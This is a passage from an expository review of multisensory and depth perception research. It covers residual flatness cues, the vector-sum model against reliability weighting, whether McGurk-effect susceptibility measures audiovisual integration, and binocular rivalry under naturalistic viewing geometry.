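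They also looked for signs of suppression in the brain. In simulations, stronger suppression improved the model's precision when cues conflicted but had no clear effect when they agreed. The researchers measured the concentration of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory chemical, in 18 people at rest. They centred the measurement on V3B/KO, an area that earlier brain imaging had linked to combining depth cues. People with more GABA there judged conflicting surfaces more precisely, with a correlation of 0.75, but the correlation was only 0.10 for congruent surfaces.

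This fits the model's prediction, but 18 people are too few for a precise estimate of the correlation, whose confidence interval ran from 0.40 to 0.91. The scanner measured a block of tissue 3 by 3 by 2 centimetres, which included parts of neighbouring areas, and could not separate GABA inside cells from GABA outside them. It is also unclear whether the relation is specific to V3B/KO. In V1 the correlation among 14 people was 0.40, which was not significant but is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.8.

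Next, the researchers tried to disturb the area by passing a weak electric current through the scalp. In 12 people tested after the stimulation, current in one direction reduced precision for surfaces with both cues, whether or not the cues agreed, but had no significant effect when only one cue was available. They found the same pattern in another experiment with 12 participants, whom they tested during the stimulation.

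The effect on congruent surfaces suggests that the brain uses some of the same mechanisms whether cues agree or conflict. But this effect also makes the experiment a poor test of suppression specifically, because changing suppression alone should mainly affect conflicting surfaces. To reproduce the results, Rideaux and Welchman had to let the current change both excitation and suppression in the model. They adjusted both using the results for single and congruent cues, and the model then predicted the loss of precision with conflicting cues fairly well.

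### From shared neurons to ordinary cue use

Neurons that prefer mismatches also respond when there is no mismatch. Opposite neurons in MSTd respond to visual or vestibular cues alone, and experimenters can measure how well they distinguish headings when both cues agree. The depth network learned to rely on filters with different receptive fields in the two eyes even though its training images contained only natural combinations of features. This is good evidence that a conflict can amplify the activity of neurons already involved in ordinary perception without recruiting a separate set.

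These neurons may matter more when cues conflict than when they agree. In Rideaux and Welchman's model, changing the strength of suppression has a large effect on precision during conflict and little effect otherwise. An experimenter who studied only conflicts would correctly discover suppression but could greatly overestimate how much it affects the perception of ordinary objects such as tables. A conflict could also engage an additional process in a later area, even if the same early neurons respond in both cases.

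Physiologists have recorded neurons with mismatched preferences, but the claim that the brain treats their activity as evidence against an interpretation still comes mostly from models. Researchers could test this claim by silencing only those neurons while an animal judges ordinary scenes. If Goncalves and Welchman are right, silencing V1 neurons with different receptive fields in the two eyes should worsen depth judgements even when the two eyes' images match normally. If Rideaux and colleagues are right, silencing opposite neurons in MSTd should impair judgements of scene motion more than judgements of self-motion.

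## Cues the experimenter did not set

A conflict test is informative only if the experimenter changed the intended cues and nothing else that the observer uses. Depth experiments often fail to meet this condition because they use a screen. When a computer draws a texture that indicates ridges and hollows, the observer's eyes still have to focus on a flat screen, and if both eyes see the same picture, disparity also indicates a flat surface. Cues that the experimenter did not intend or did not model are called residual cues. Because of them, a display meant to isolate texture may contain an unintended conflict between texture and cues to flatness.

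A residual cue can be hard to notice in the results. Suppose an observer gives texture a weight of 0.3, disparity 0.5 and focus 0.2. In the matching method described earlier, both displays appear on the same screen, so focus indicates that each is flat. The experimenter measures weights of 0.3/0.8 (0.375) for texture and 0.5/0.8 (0.625) for disparity, which add up to one and give no sign of a third cue. If the experimenter instead carves a real surface and paints a distorted pattern on it, only the texture is wrong. Focus then agrees with disparity, because both depend on the surface's actual shape, and their combined weight is 0.7.

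### Real ridges and simulated ones

Buckley and Frisby (1993), in *Interaction of stereo, texture and outline cues in the shape perception*, reported five conflict experiments using ridges with parabolic or triangular cross-sections. Real upright ridges and stereograms of similar ridges produced quite different patterns of cue use, and disparity dominated on the real ones. One suggestion was that blur caused the difference. The peak and base of a real ridge are at different distances, so they can't both be in perfect focus, but on a screen they can.

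Frisby, Buckley and Horsman (1995), in *Integration of stereo, texture, and outline cues during pinhole viewing*, tested this suggestion by having people look through pinholes. A pinhole keeps an image sharp however the eye focuses, so it removes most of the information from focus. With real upright ridges, texture and outline then had more influence and disparity dominated less, as expected if blur had been supporting disparity. Experiments that use only stereograms may therefore underestimate how much people follow disparity when they look at solid objects.

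The size of this error should depend on the scene. Focus is measured in dioptres, calculated as one divided by the distance in metres. A table top extending from 40 to 60 cm away spans 2.5 − 1.67 = 0.83 dioptres, whereas a ridge 15 mm deep at 40 cm spans only 0.09. An image typically looks blurred only when focus is off by more than a few tenths of a dioptre, so missing focus cues probably matter more for the table top than for the ridge.

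Dot stereograms have another residual cue, texture. To isolate disparity, experimenters usually draw every dot round and the same size on the screen. But a surface facing the observer would produce identical round dots, so the texture indicates a slant of zero.

Chang, Thompson and colleagues (2020) tested whether this conflict affected two macaques in *Optimized but Not Maximized Cue Integration for 3D Visual Perception*. The monkeys saw planes made of round dots and reported which side was nearest by looking at one of eight targets. When only one eye saw the plane, they did no better than chance, so the dots contained no usable perspective cue. The researchers then varied the number of dots from 5 to 250 on planes slanted by 60 degrees. If the conflict affected the monkeys, more dots should have made the flat texture more convincing and reduced precision. Instead, precision rose at first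 and did not change significantly beyond 75 dots.

Chang and colleagues conclude that the conflict did not affect performance, but their task may not have been sensitive enough to detect an effect. A flat texture should make a plane look less slanted without favouring one side, so a monkey that saw a slant of 40 degrees instead of 60 could still choose the correct side. Precision might also have levelled off because extra dots both improved the disparity cue and strengthened the evidence for flatness.

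### Why more cues make a surface look deeper

Surfaces often look deeper when experimenters add a cue. Johnston, Cumming and Parker found this in *Integration of depth modules* when they added texture to stereograms. But when texture conflicted with disparity, a weighted average of the two cues described people's judgements well. Texture's weight was small, but somewhat larger at a greater viewing distance.

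The increase in perceived depth when a second cue is added is a problem for simple averaging. If each cue gives the right depth on average, averaging the two should give the same depth. Defenders of reliability weighting can explain the increase with residual cues to flatness. With only one intended cue, these flatness cues have a large share of the total reliability and pull the estimate towards zero. A second intended cue reduces their share.

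Suppose a surface is 10 mm deep, but looks 6 mm deep from one cue and 8 mm deep from another. If both cues are accurate and the shortfall comes from flatness cues, which indicate zero depth, the first cue must be 1.5 times as reliable as the flatness cues, because 1.5/(1.5 + 1) = 0.6. The second must be 4 times as reliable, because 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. With both cues, the surface should look about 8.5 mm deep (10 × 5.5/6.5). Without flatness cues, a weighted average of the two estimates would fall between 6 and 8 mm.

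Domini (2023), in *The case against probabilistic inference*, uses the vector sum model to explain the increase without appealing to flatness cues. He defines a cue's strength as the rate at which perceived depth rises with true depth. This rate is usually not 1 and depends on the cue's quality. A regular pattern of polka dots is a strong texture cue, and an irregular blotchy pattern is a weak one. In the model, two cues combine as if their separate estimates were the sides of a rectangle and perceived depth were its diagonal.

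In the example, the strengths are 0.6 and 0.8, so the surface should look √(6² + 8²) = 10 mm deep with both cues. The table compares this prediction with that of the flatness explanation.

| Cues to a surface 10 mm deep | Weighted average with hidden flatness cues | Vector sum |
|---|---|---|
| First cue only | 6 mm | 6 mm |
| Second cue only | 8 mm | 8 mm |
| Both cues | 8.5 mm | 10 mm |
| Second cue only, flatness cues twice as reliable | 6.7 mm | 8 mm |

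The last row shows the clearest difference. In the vector sum model, a cue that indicates zero depth adds zero squared to the total, so it has no more effect than a missing cue.

Domini argues that the goal of this process is stability. Overcast weather weakens shading without changing the object's shape. If shading is the second cue and its strength falls from 0.8 to 0.4, depth from shading alone falls from 8 to 4 mm, but the vector sum falls only from 10 to 7.2 mm. The model also works without information about how reliable each cue is.

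Domini also appeals to experience. According to reliability weighting, an unreliable cue should give a different depth each time, but a picture with a poor texture looks equally shallow every time. This is suggestive at best, because people could easily overlook a change of a few per cent between glances. He also asks how the brain could learn accurate estimates without access to the true shapes of objects. The experiments on reweighting showed that touch provides feedback, although touch is also fallible.

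Experiments with small conflicts can't easily distinguish the theories. If the first cue indicates 11 mm and the second 10 mm, the vector sum is √(6.6² + 8²), or 10.37 mm. An observer who combined the cues this way would match the surface to a congruent one 10.37 mm deep, so the experimenter would calculate a weight of 0.37 for the first cue. Reliability weighting predicts 0.36 from the thresholds that cues of these strengths would produce. Kemp and colleagues show that an approximation of the vector sum model makes the same predictions as reliability weighting for Hillis and colleagues' slant-matching experiment. A weight measured with a small conflict can therefore correctly describe how an observer responds to small conflicts, even if the observer does not average the cues.

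Both theories assume that the cues provide comparable estimates. Aubuchon and Fleming (2026) point out in *Cooperative integration of shading and texture in 3D shape perception* that patterns such as shading and texture often don't specify depth, but relate to different properties of a surface. If so, the brain would have to convert them to a common property before averaging them or taking their vector sum.

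### Three experiments with corrugated surfaces

Kemp and colleagues tested the vector sum model in three experiments. In the first, eleven participants, three of whom were the researchers, looked at surfaces with smooth horizontal corrugations between 2.5 and 15 mm deep, at a distance of 40 or 80 cm. In one condition, disparity indicated the corrugations, and small dots of constant size gave almost no texture information. In another, polka dots and shading indicated the corrugations, but disparity indicated a flat surface. In the third, all the cues agreed. Participants adjusted the width of a wavy line on the screen until it matched the depth they saw.

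Surfaces with all the cues looked deeper than those with disparity alone or with texture and shading alone. For each person and distance, the researchers measured how steeply perceived depth rose with simulated depth when only one type of cue was available, then used these two slopes to predict the slope for the combined display. The model had no adjustable parameters, and the measured slopes were on average 0.96 times the predicted ones. Its predictions for individuals were less accurate, with a correlation of 0.79.

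The settings were also too large on average in five of the six combinations of cue and distance. Hidden flatness cues can't explain this, because averaging accurate estimates with zero can only reduce depth. The vector sum model doesn't easily explain it either. Kemp and colleagues suggest that perception is tuned to scenes with many cues, and that people underestimate depth when some are missing. But their displays lacked several ordinary cues, and the settings were still too large. Perhaps participants made the line wider than the depth they saw, in which case the size of their settings doesn't show whether their perception was accurate.

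Reliability weighting predicts that settings should vary less when all the cues are available, but they didn't. Kemp and colleagues take this as evidence that the variation comes from using the line and not from seeing the surface. If so, the result is still compatible with reliability weighting. Suppose perceived depth varies with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and adjusting the line adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 3 mm. The settings then have a standard deviation of 3.16 mm. If a second, equally reliable cue reduces the standard deviation of perceived depth to 0.71 mm, that of the settings only falls to 3.08 mm, a difference that would be hard to detect with seven settings per condition.

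In the second experiment, eight of the participants saw two surfaces in succession and chose the deeper one. Their thresholds were lower with all the cues than with either alone. The vector sum model and reliability weighting predicted the combined thresholds about equally well, as expected from their shared formula. In the vector sum model, however, the noise comes from memory and not from the cues. If people need a 1 mm difference in perceived depth to tell the surfaces apart despite this noise, single cues with strengths of 0.6 and 0.8 give thresholds of 1.67 and 1.25 mm, and the two combined, with a strength of 1, give a threshold of 1 mm.

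The researchers confirmed that people's thresholds were lower when the slopes from the first experiment were steeper, after they allowed for thresholds rising with depth and excluded one condition as an outlier. This link between two quite different tasks gives the theory some support, but the flatness explanation predicts a similar link. A more reliable cue outweighs the flatness cues more easily, which makes the slope steeper, and it also lets people detect smaller differences.

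The third experiment was the most direct test because it deliberately strengthened flatness cues. In its first part, seven people, including two of the researchers, judged corrugations indicated by polka dots and shading. Shutter glasses either blocked one eye or let both eyes see the same image. With both eyes open, disparity indicated a flat picture, and disparity is very reliable at such short distances. A weighted average of the cues should therefore have made the surfaces look much flatter, but they looked about as deep as they did with one eye blocked.

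The second part, with seven other people, reversed the cues. Disparity indicated the corrugations, while the texture was either tiny dots or large round polka dots that clearly indicated a flat surface. Again, the researchers found no significant difference in perceived depth between the two textures.

A non-significant result from seven people is weak evidence that there is no effect, so Kemp and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two models predict the data. In the first part, the results were about 4.8 times as probable if the flatness cue had no effect as if it had one. In the second, the ratio was only 2.4, which they describe as anecdotal evidence.

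### The case for keeping flatness cues

Defenders of reliability weighting can draw a good reply to the third experiment from models of large conflicts. Disparity indicates that a picture is flat, while its texture may indicate corrugations 15 mm deep. People also have years of practice with pictures, in which disparity gives the shape of the paper and texture gives the shape of the scene. An observer who infers that the two cues come from different surfaces should not combine them, so a reliable flatness cue would have little or no effect. A less reliable flatness cue, such as focus, would conflict less obviously, so the observer might still average it with the others.

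On this account, hidden flatness cues could have reduced depth in the first experiment even though obvious ones did not in the third. But the theory can then explain either result unless its defenders say in advance which conflicts are large enough for people to separate the cues. The account does predict that flat disparity should reduce perceived depth for very shallow corrugations, where the conflict is small compared with the noise. The average values that Kemp and colleagues fitted to their thresholds give a cue of strength 1 a threshold of 0.13 × 2.5 + 1.66, or about 2 mm, for corrugations 2.5 mm deep, so the conflict is only slightly larger than the threshold.

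The researchers found no sign that the effect of flat disparity depended on simulated depth, which counts against this reply. But even if flat disparity had half the weight, the shallowest corrugations would look only 1.25 mm flatter. With seven participants, an effect of that size would be easy to miss.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether flat disparity matters. Kemp and colleagues cite a study in which switching from one eye to two did not change the perceived depth of a textured cylinder. Hibbard and colleagues cite one in which photographs appeared to have more depth when people viewed them with one eye, or with both eyes through a device that showed each eye the same image and kept the lines of sight parallel. Both methods remove binocular cues to the paper's position. The two studies need not contradict each other, because photographs contain many more cues than the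 corrugated surfaces did, and people made different kinds of judgement about them.

Experiments with real objects can also test the flatness explanation, because no screen produces residual cues. Kemp and colleagues report that added cues also increased perceived depth when people grasped real objects. A defender of the explanation could still say that people expect surfaces to be fairly flat unless they have good evidence otherwise. That expectation would reduce perceived depth much as a flatness cue does, and a second cue would weaken its influence.

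No single version of the flatness explanation accounts for all of these results. The vector sum model predicts most of them with fewer assumptions, though the evidence for it comes from small groups of participants that included some of the researchers.

### Surfaces compared side by side

In the second corrugation experiment, people compared two surfaces with a 1.7-second gap between them. Linton (2023), in *Minimal theory of 3D vision*, objects to this kind of test. He argues that if texture and disparity merge into a single perception of depth, they should do so in ordinary viewing, where people see objects next to one another and without interruption. Researchers nearly always separate the stimuli in time or space, so two displays with different combinations of cues may seem identical only because the observer has to compare one with a memory of the other.

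Linton proposes placing bars beside the test surface, with disparities that put them in a plane facing the observer. If texture makes the surface look slanted, it should look slanted relative to the bars. He made an illustration of this kind and saw no slant from the pictorial cues. He explains this by arguing that only disparity produces depth that people literally see, while texture, shading and motion affect how they automatically judge the scene.

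He supports this with experiments in which people's numerical judgements and direct comparisons disagree. In one, people judged a moving display seen with one eye to have 15% more depth than a display with both motion and disparity. Yet when they closed one eye while watching the second display, leaving only motion, they all reported a marked loss of depth. In another, people judged that a growing image and a point with changing disparity had moved similar distances in depth, 15.2 and 16.4 cm, but they saw considerable depth between the two.

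These results are good evidence that a judgement of depth can differ from what a direct comparison reveals, but weaker evidence that texture and motion produce no visible depth. Closing one eye removes a cue that people had been averaging, but it also causes a conspicuous change. Placing bars next to a surface also changes the cues, because the observer can then compare disparities directly. This makes disparity more reliable, so reliability weighting would also predict that texture has less influence.

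The objection is a bigger problem for applying laboratory weights to ordinary scenes. If neighbouring objects change the reliability of disparity, the weights for an isolated patch in the dark won't apply to the same patch on a crowded table, even if people average the cues in both cases. But a blank interval can't by itself explain why thresholds fall when a second cue is present, since people have to remember the first surface in every condition.

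### Cue contributions in photographs

Experimenters can change one cue in a photograph of a full scene instead of using isolated patches. Hibbard and colleagues describe a study that used pairs of photographs taken from camera positions 0, 7 or 14 cm apart. Wider spacing increases disparity and leaves the pictorial cues largely unchanged. Perceived depth increased with the spacing, but much less than it would have if people had relied only on disparity, so the pictorial cues must have contributed substantially. Even at a spacing of 0 cm, disparity was still present and indicated the flat surface of the picture.

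In their own study, described earlier, Hibbard and colleagues avoided this by showing the single photographs to only one eye. Disparity increased average perceived depth by about 10%, from 14.5 to 16 mm, and reduced the standard deviation of repeated settings from 1.74 to 1.54 mm. The increase in depth was consistent across points in the scenes but not across participants. When they analysed each person separately, the average increase was 6% and did not differ significantly from zero, so other people might not show an increase.

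Hibbard and colleagues give several possible explanations for the extra depth. Focus and slight head movements still indicated a flat screen, and disparity may have reduced the influence of these cues. The cameras were 6.5 cm apart, slightly more than the average distance between adult eyes, but the difference is too small to explain the whole effect. People may also have misjudged depth from disparity, or combined the cues by some rule other than averaging.

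The vector sum model could fit the result if disparity alone gave a depth of √(16² − 14.5²), or about 6.8 mm. To test this, an experimenter would need to show the disparities of the same plants without their texture, shading and overlap, which a photograph does not allow. Computer-rendered scenes would make it easier to vary these cues separately, as Hibbard and colleagues suggest. A display with several focal distances could also match focus to the depicted scene, so that experimenters could measure how much the flat screen had reduced perceived depth.

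## Mismatched speech and mismatched eyes as test cases

Researchers use conflicts in depth experiments to learn how people weigh particular cues. Psychologists also use conflicts to compare people, assuming that a person's response to a mismatch reveals something about their everyday perception. The most popular test of this kind uses mismatched speech. In another well-known conflict, each eye sees a different picture. Researchers have used it to study topics ranging from eye dominance to inhibition in the brain, although hardly anyone notices its effects outside the laboratory.

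### The McGurk effect as a measure of integration

In 1976, Harry McGurk and John MacDonald dubbed a voice saying "ba-ba" onto a film of a face saying "ga-ga". According to the review *Visual Influences on Auditory Behavioral, Neural, and Perceptual Processes*, about 98% of adults reported "da-da", and the illusion did not fade with repetition, even though participants knew the voice and face did not match. The illusion also occurs when the voice and face differ in gender, or when moving points of light replace the face.

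The McGurk effect interested researchers because seeing a speaker helps people understand speech in noise. *Functional localization of audiovisual speech using near infrared spectroscopy* describes a test in which people identified 45% of words from the sound alone, 14% from the lips alone, and 87% from both. Adding the first two scores would have predicted about 58%. Measuring this benefit takes many different words or sentences, because listeners remember the ones they have heard. Experimenters can test the McGurk effect by repeating only a few short clips.

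Since "da" matches neither the voice nor the face, a listener who hears it seems to have merged information from both. Researchers therefore began to use susceptibility, the share of trials on which a person has the illusion, to measure how well that person integrates sight and sound. In *Audiovisual speech perception* (2022), Van Engen, Dey and colleagues describe this use of susceptibility as frequent. By the time of Van Engen's lay summary *The McGurk illusion* (2021), the original article had about 7,500 citations.

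Later studies found that people differ far more than the figure of 98% suggests. Brown, Hedayati and colleagues (2018), in *What accounts for individual differences in susceptibility to the McGurk effect?*, found an average susceptibility of 54%, with individuals ranging from 0 to 99%. They also cite evidence that a person's susceptibility is stable for as long as a year. Susceptibility therefore measures something about the person, though not necessarily integration.

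### Susceptibility and everyday listening

Van Engen, Xie and Chandrasekaran (2017), in *Audiovisual sentence recognition not predicted by susceptibility to the McGurk effect*, tested the assumption in young adults with normal hearing. They measured each person's susceptibility and how much seeing the speaker helped that person recognize sentences in noise. If one process were responsible for both, the most susceptible people should have gained the most. But susceptibility explained no more than 4% of the variance in any of the twelve types of noisy speech, equivalent to a correlation of 0.2.

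Measurement error could make the correlation between susceptibility and the benefit of seeing a speaker look weaker than it is. The benefit is the difference between two scores, each with its own error. A test's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between people. If reliability were 0.9 for susceptibility and 0.5 for the benefit, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.3 × √(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.2. But even a correlation of 0.3 would be far too weak for researchers to use a person's susceptibility as a measure of their benefit.

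Integration also may not be a separate skill that a test could measure. In 2016, Tye-Murray and colleagues found that people's scores on words they only heard and words they only lipread accurately predicted their scores on words they both heard and lipread. If people differ only in how well they hear and lipread, no conflict test can rank them by how well they integrate.

Brown and colleagues tested people online to see which other abilities might explain susceptibility, and included 156 of them in the main statistical model. Attention, processing speed, working memory and the tendency to hear sharp boundaries between speech sounds did not predict susceptibility. Lipreading did, but only slightly. The correlation was 0.16 for identifying consonants from silent video and 0.29 for identifying where in the mouth the speaker formed them. The second measure explains about 8% of the variance.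 Predictions of a person's susceptibility based on it would typically be off by 27 percentage points, compared with 29 for guessing the average every time.

Such large differences between people also make group comparisons unreliable. Brown and colleagues cite a survey of autism studies in which susceptibility ranged from 45% lower to 10% higher than in control groups, with the smallest differences in the largest samples. If susceptibility has a standard deviation of 29 points, the difference between two groups of 15 has a standard error of about 11 points, so a difference of 20 points in either direction could arise by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, researchers would need about 130 people in each group.

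Earlier studies found that native Mandarin speakers experienced the McGurk illusion less than English speakers did, but Magnotti, Basu Mallick and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The McGurk effect is similar in native Mandarin Chinese and American English speakers* that the two groups experience it to a similar degree.

### Fusion or a misread face

The traditional explanation of the illusion is fusion. Speakers form "b" with the lips, "d" with the tongue behind the teeth and "g" at the back of the mouth. On this account, the brain combines a sound made at the front with a movement made at the back and arrives at the consonant in between.

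Tiippana (2014) points out in *What is the McGurk effect?* that "d" may not be new information, because people often misread a silent "ga" as "da". In one of her studies, a voice said "epe" while a face said "eke", and people mainly heard "ete". Without sound, they read the same face as "eke" 42% of the time and as "ete" 45% of the time. In another study, a voice said "apa" while a face said "aka", and people mainly heard "aka". When that face was silent, they identified it correctly every time.

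Misreading and integration can both contribute. Suppose the brain multiplies the support that each consonant gets from the voice and from the face, much as an ideal observer multiplies probability curves. The table uses Tiippana's percentages for "t" and "k" in the silent face, and the other numbers are invented for illustration.

| Consonant | Support from the voice | Support from the face | Product | Share of the total |
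|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 90 | 1 | 90 | 17% |
| t | 8 | 45 | 360 | 67% |
| k | 2 | 42 | 84 | 16% |

The voice alone strongly favours "p", while the face hardly distinguishes "t" from "k". Together they favour "t", because the face almost rules out "p" and the voice fits "t" better than "k". If the face had clearly indicated "k", the same calculation could have produced "k". So hearing the third consonant is no better evidence of integration than hearing the one on the speaker's lips.

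*Investigation of Cross-Language and Stimulus-Dependent Effects on the McGurk Effect*, which Tiippana and three colleagues published in 2023, supports this view. Finnish and Japanese participants who more often misread a face silently saying "ka" as "ta" also more often heard "ta" when that face was paired with a voice saying "pa" (correlations of 0.40 and 0.38). Those who more often read the face correctly also tended to hear "ka" more often with the voice added (0.43 and 0.30).

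### The default account

A rival account treats the illusion as a failure of integration. *Rethinking the Mechanisms Underlying the McGurk Illusion* (Gonzales, Backer and colleagues, 2021) first proposed that "da" and "ta" are default answers for unclear lip movements. With one talker, nineteen people saw a silent "ga" as "da" or "ta" 43% of the time and as "ga" or "ka" only about 20%. With a second talker and twelve new people, the figures were 7% and 23%. The second group still mostly heard "da", "ta" or "tha" when they had the illusion, so misreading the face can't be the whole explanation. Multiplying the evidence from the face and voice could still favour "d" or "t" for the second talker if the voice fitted them more than about three times as well as "g" or "k".

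Iqbal, Shahin and colleagues (2023), in *The McGurk Illusion*, suggest that the default comes from hearing rather than vision. In their account, the sight of a moving mouth first suppresses the brain's representation of the sound. Normally, the visible consonant then replaces it. But "ga" is hard to lip-read, so this second step fails, and the auditory system falls back on "d", "t" or "th", which are common in speech.

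To test this, the researchers replaced one consonant with silence in 75 real and made-up words and asked 34 people to type exactly what they heard. People often filled the gap with "d", "t" or "th". Those who did this more often also tended to hear these sounds more often in the McGurk test (correlation 0.40). Allowing for sampling error, the true correlation could be from about 0.07 to 0.65. Sixteen of the 34 never had the illusion, so much of the correlation depends on the other 18. A general habit of typing "d" when unsure would also produce a correlation between the tests.

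Another result from Iqbal and colleagues fits the account poorly. When they removed a stop consonant (a sound such as "b", made by briefly blocking the air) from a real word, nobody wrongly heard "d", "t" or "th" in its place. People made this error most often when a sound such as "s" or "sh" was missing from a made-up word. The default therefore depends on what the neighbouring sounds suggest, and it is unclear why suppressing a "b" should trigger it.

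Iqbal and colleagues conclude that, if the default account is right, the McGurk effect is a poor measure of integration, because the people most susceptible to it would be those whose integration fails. But they reject the argument that the effect is uninformative because mismatched speech is rare. They argue that stimuli that never occur in real life can help researchers discover mechanisms, and add that mismatches are now common in video calls.

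### Differences between matched and mismatched speech

On a third account, the brain detects the mismatch and then tries to resolve it. Pratt, Bleich and Mittelman (2015), in *Spatio-temporal distribution of brain activity associated with audio-visually congruent and incongruent speech*, recorded electrical brain activity from twenty people. When people had the illusion, activity in auditory areas and in Wernicke's area, which is important for understanding speech, was lower before 100 and higher around 100 milliseconds. Activity in Broca's area, which is important for producing speech, rose only for matched speech, 30 to 70 milliseconds after the consonant began. Pratt and colleagues propose that the brain tries to resolve a mismatch after about 140 milliseconds, and that people have the illusion if it succeeds.

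The same mismatched clip sometimes produces the illusion and sometimes doesn't, so researchers can compare brain activity between the two outcomes without changing the stimulus. But Pratt and colleagues cite evidence that brain activity before a clip starts also predicts whether a person will have the illusion. Some of the differences that appear after the clip starts could therefore reflect the person's earlier state rather than an attempt to resolve the conflict.

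*Neural Correlates of Modality-Sensitive Deviance Detection in the Audiovisual Oddball Paradigm* (Randazzo, Priefer and colleagues, 2020) describes another proposed difference. When heard and seen speech match, visual areas may influence auditory areas through a fast, direct pathway. When they don't, a slower pathway through the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain, carries feedback about the mismatch. Iqbal and colleagues cite an experiment in which magnetic stimulation of this region reduced the illusion, which shows that the region contributes to it. To show that the illusion shares a mechanism with everyday listening, researchers would also need to find that the same stimulation reduces the benefit of seeing a speaker.

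Brown and colleagues also note that people identify matched and McGurk syllables at different speeds, and rate an illusory "da" as a poorer example of the sound than a real one. They see a growing consensus that people process the two kinds of speech differently.

These differences do not establish separate processes. In the table, the winning consonant has only 67% of the total support, whereas clear matched speech would give it nearly all. A single process could take a different amount of time when the evidence is divided, and people could notice that the result is a poor "t". A better comparison would use matched syllables with enough added noise to make them as ambiguous as the mismatched ones. If speed and brain activity still differed, the conflict itself would be a more likely cause.

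### One computation for both

Magnotti and Beauchamp (2017), in *A Causal Inference Model Explains Perception of the McGurk Effect*, model the perception of any pairing of voice and face with the same causal inference described earlier for flashes and sounds. The model has to explain why people merge a spoken "ba" with a visible "ga" but not a spoken "ga" with a visible "ba", which they tend to hear as "ga" or "bga". Randazzo and colleagues suggest that both signals are especially clear in the second pairing. That fits causal inference, because a mismatch between two clear signals is unlikely to come from noise.

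Experiments on timing also suggest a shared process. *Perception of incongruent audiovisual English consonants* cites studies in which a delay between voice and face reduced both the illusion and the ordinary benefit of seeing a speaker. *A causal inference explanation for enhancement of multisensory integration by co-articulation* concludes that listeners may judge whether a voice and a face share a source by where and when a person is speaking and what they are saying, but not by who is speaking. This would explain why a voice and a face of different genders still produce the illusion.

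Causal inference can also explain why susceptibility predicts so little. Suppose two people hear and lipread equally well, but one accepts much larger mismatches as coming from a single speaker. When they listen to a friend in a noisy café, the voice and face agree closely, so both combine them and benefit equally. When a spoken "ba" is paired with a visible "ga", the more tolerant listener combines them and hears "da", while the other keeps them apart and hears "ba". Their susceptibilities could be 100% and 0%, even though they integrate ordinary speech identically.

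This defence justifies using the illusion to study integration, but not to rank people by how well they integrate. The McGurk effect measures a person's tolerance of mismatches as well as how they combine voice and face, and ordinary speech seldom tests that tolerance. Even a person who reports "ba" may have used the face to some extent. Brown and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who repeated what they had heard moved their lips differently after mismatched speech, even when they did not experience the illusion.

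Tiippana argues that the illusion is informative if experimenters also measure how people perceive the voice and the face separately. With those measurements, they can tell whether a group hears "da" more often because its members misread "ga". They would still need mismatches of several sizes to separate tolerance from integration, for the same reason that they can't work out cue weights from a single large conflict.

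### Binocular rivalry in a plausible scene

If one eye sees stripes that lean left and the other sees stripes that lean right, people usually see one set for a few seconds, then the other, with patchy mixtures in between. This is called binocular rivalry. In the laboratory, both patterns usually appear to be in the same place, which is impossible for two solid objects.

The eyes' images also conflict in ordinary scenes, wherever a nearby object hides a strip of background from one eye. If the object is at distance n, the background at distance f and the eyes a distance i apart, the strip is about

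i(1/n − 1/f)

radians wide. For a computer monitor 60 cm away, a wall at 2 metres and eyes 6.3 cm apart, this is about 4.2 degrees, roughly twice the width of a thumb at arm's length. One eye sees wall where the other sees monitor, yet people hardly ever see the two alternate.

Han, Blake and colleagues (2024) used virtual reality in *Binocular rivalry under naturalistic geometry* to test whether the impossible layout of laboratory displays causes rivalry. Participants looked down a corridor with a textured floor, doors and pictures, and squeezed triggers to report what they saw during two-minute trials. In the first experiment, fourteen people saw two striped patches, one with each eye. The patches were either at the same distance, as in the laboratory, or 7 metres apart in depth. The second layout is only partly plausible, because in ordinary life an eye can miss a whole nearby object only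 if something blocks its view.

The extra depth made little difference. With static stripes, perception alternated 30.2 times per trial when the patches were at the same distance and 28.8 times when they were at different distances. With moving stripes, it alternated 28.9 and 29.7 times, respectively. For static stripes, the data were about twice as probable if depth had no effect as if it had one, and for moving stripes three times as probable, which is only weak evidence that the layout is irrelevant. With moving stripes, people saw a single pattern for more of the time when the patches were at different distances (85% compared with 79%), the opposite of what we would expect if plausible geometry prevented rivalry.

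The second experiment used a layout that could really occur. A patch 0.7 metres away completely hid a second patch, 8 metres away, from one eye, while the other eye could see the edge of the far patch. Eight people reported an average of 23 alternations per trial with moving stripes and 24 with static ones. They saw one complete view about 54% of the time and a mixture for the rest.

Rivalry can therefore occur with ordinary geometry, but the experiment doesn't rule out that geometry affects its strength. Han and colleagues had no implausible layout with same-sized patches for comparison, so they tested whether the number of alternations was greater than zero. That test is easy to pass because the number can't be negative. The number of alternations also varied widely between participants, with standard deviations of 17 to 19.

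To estimate how often such conflicts arise, the researchers simulated a room with two flat objects and varied the objects' positions and the point of fixation. At each separation in depth, 10–30% of the arrangements produced conflicts too large to fuse. Real rooms contain more objects, which should produce more conflicts. But the researchers chose the arrangements, so these percentages do not measure how often people encounter such conflicts. Measuring that would require sampling scenes and gaze directions from daily life, as Brunswik proposed.

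### Why rivalry goes unnoticed

One reason people rarely notice rivalry is probably that they don't look at one spot for long enough. In the corridor, perception switched about once every four or five seconds, but people normally move their eyes several times a second, and sudden changes in the image disrupt rivalry. Shimojo and Nakayama had earlier found few alternations in layouts consistent with one object hiding part of another. Their displays lasted four seconds, and the conflicting regions were less than a third of a degree wide, compared with 2.5 degrees in the corridor. When Han and colleagues made their patches 80% smaller and showed them for four seconds, people also reported few changes. A brief laboratory display may thus match the timing of ordinary viewing better than a two-minute trial in a realistic corridor.

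Attention may also matter. The participants had to watch for alternations, while people in daily life attend to whatever interests them and may not notice an area of conflict at the edge of a monitor. People may also tend to see the more useful view. With static stripes, participants saw both patches 34% of the time and only the near one 20% of the time. With moving stripes, the difference was similar but not statistically significant.

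The headset also left out the blur of out-of-focus objects, a cue that may be important, as did the flat screens in the depth experiments. Both patches could therefore look sharp at once. Blur weakens an image in rivalry, so in a real corridor it should favour the eye with a clear view of whatever the person is looking at. The same mechanism that makes two sharp images alternate endlessly could then help people see past obstacles without noticing any conflict.

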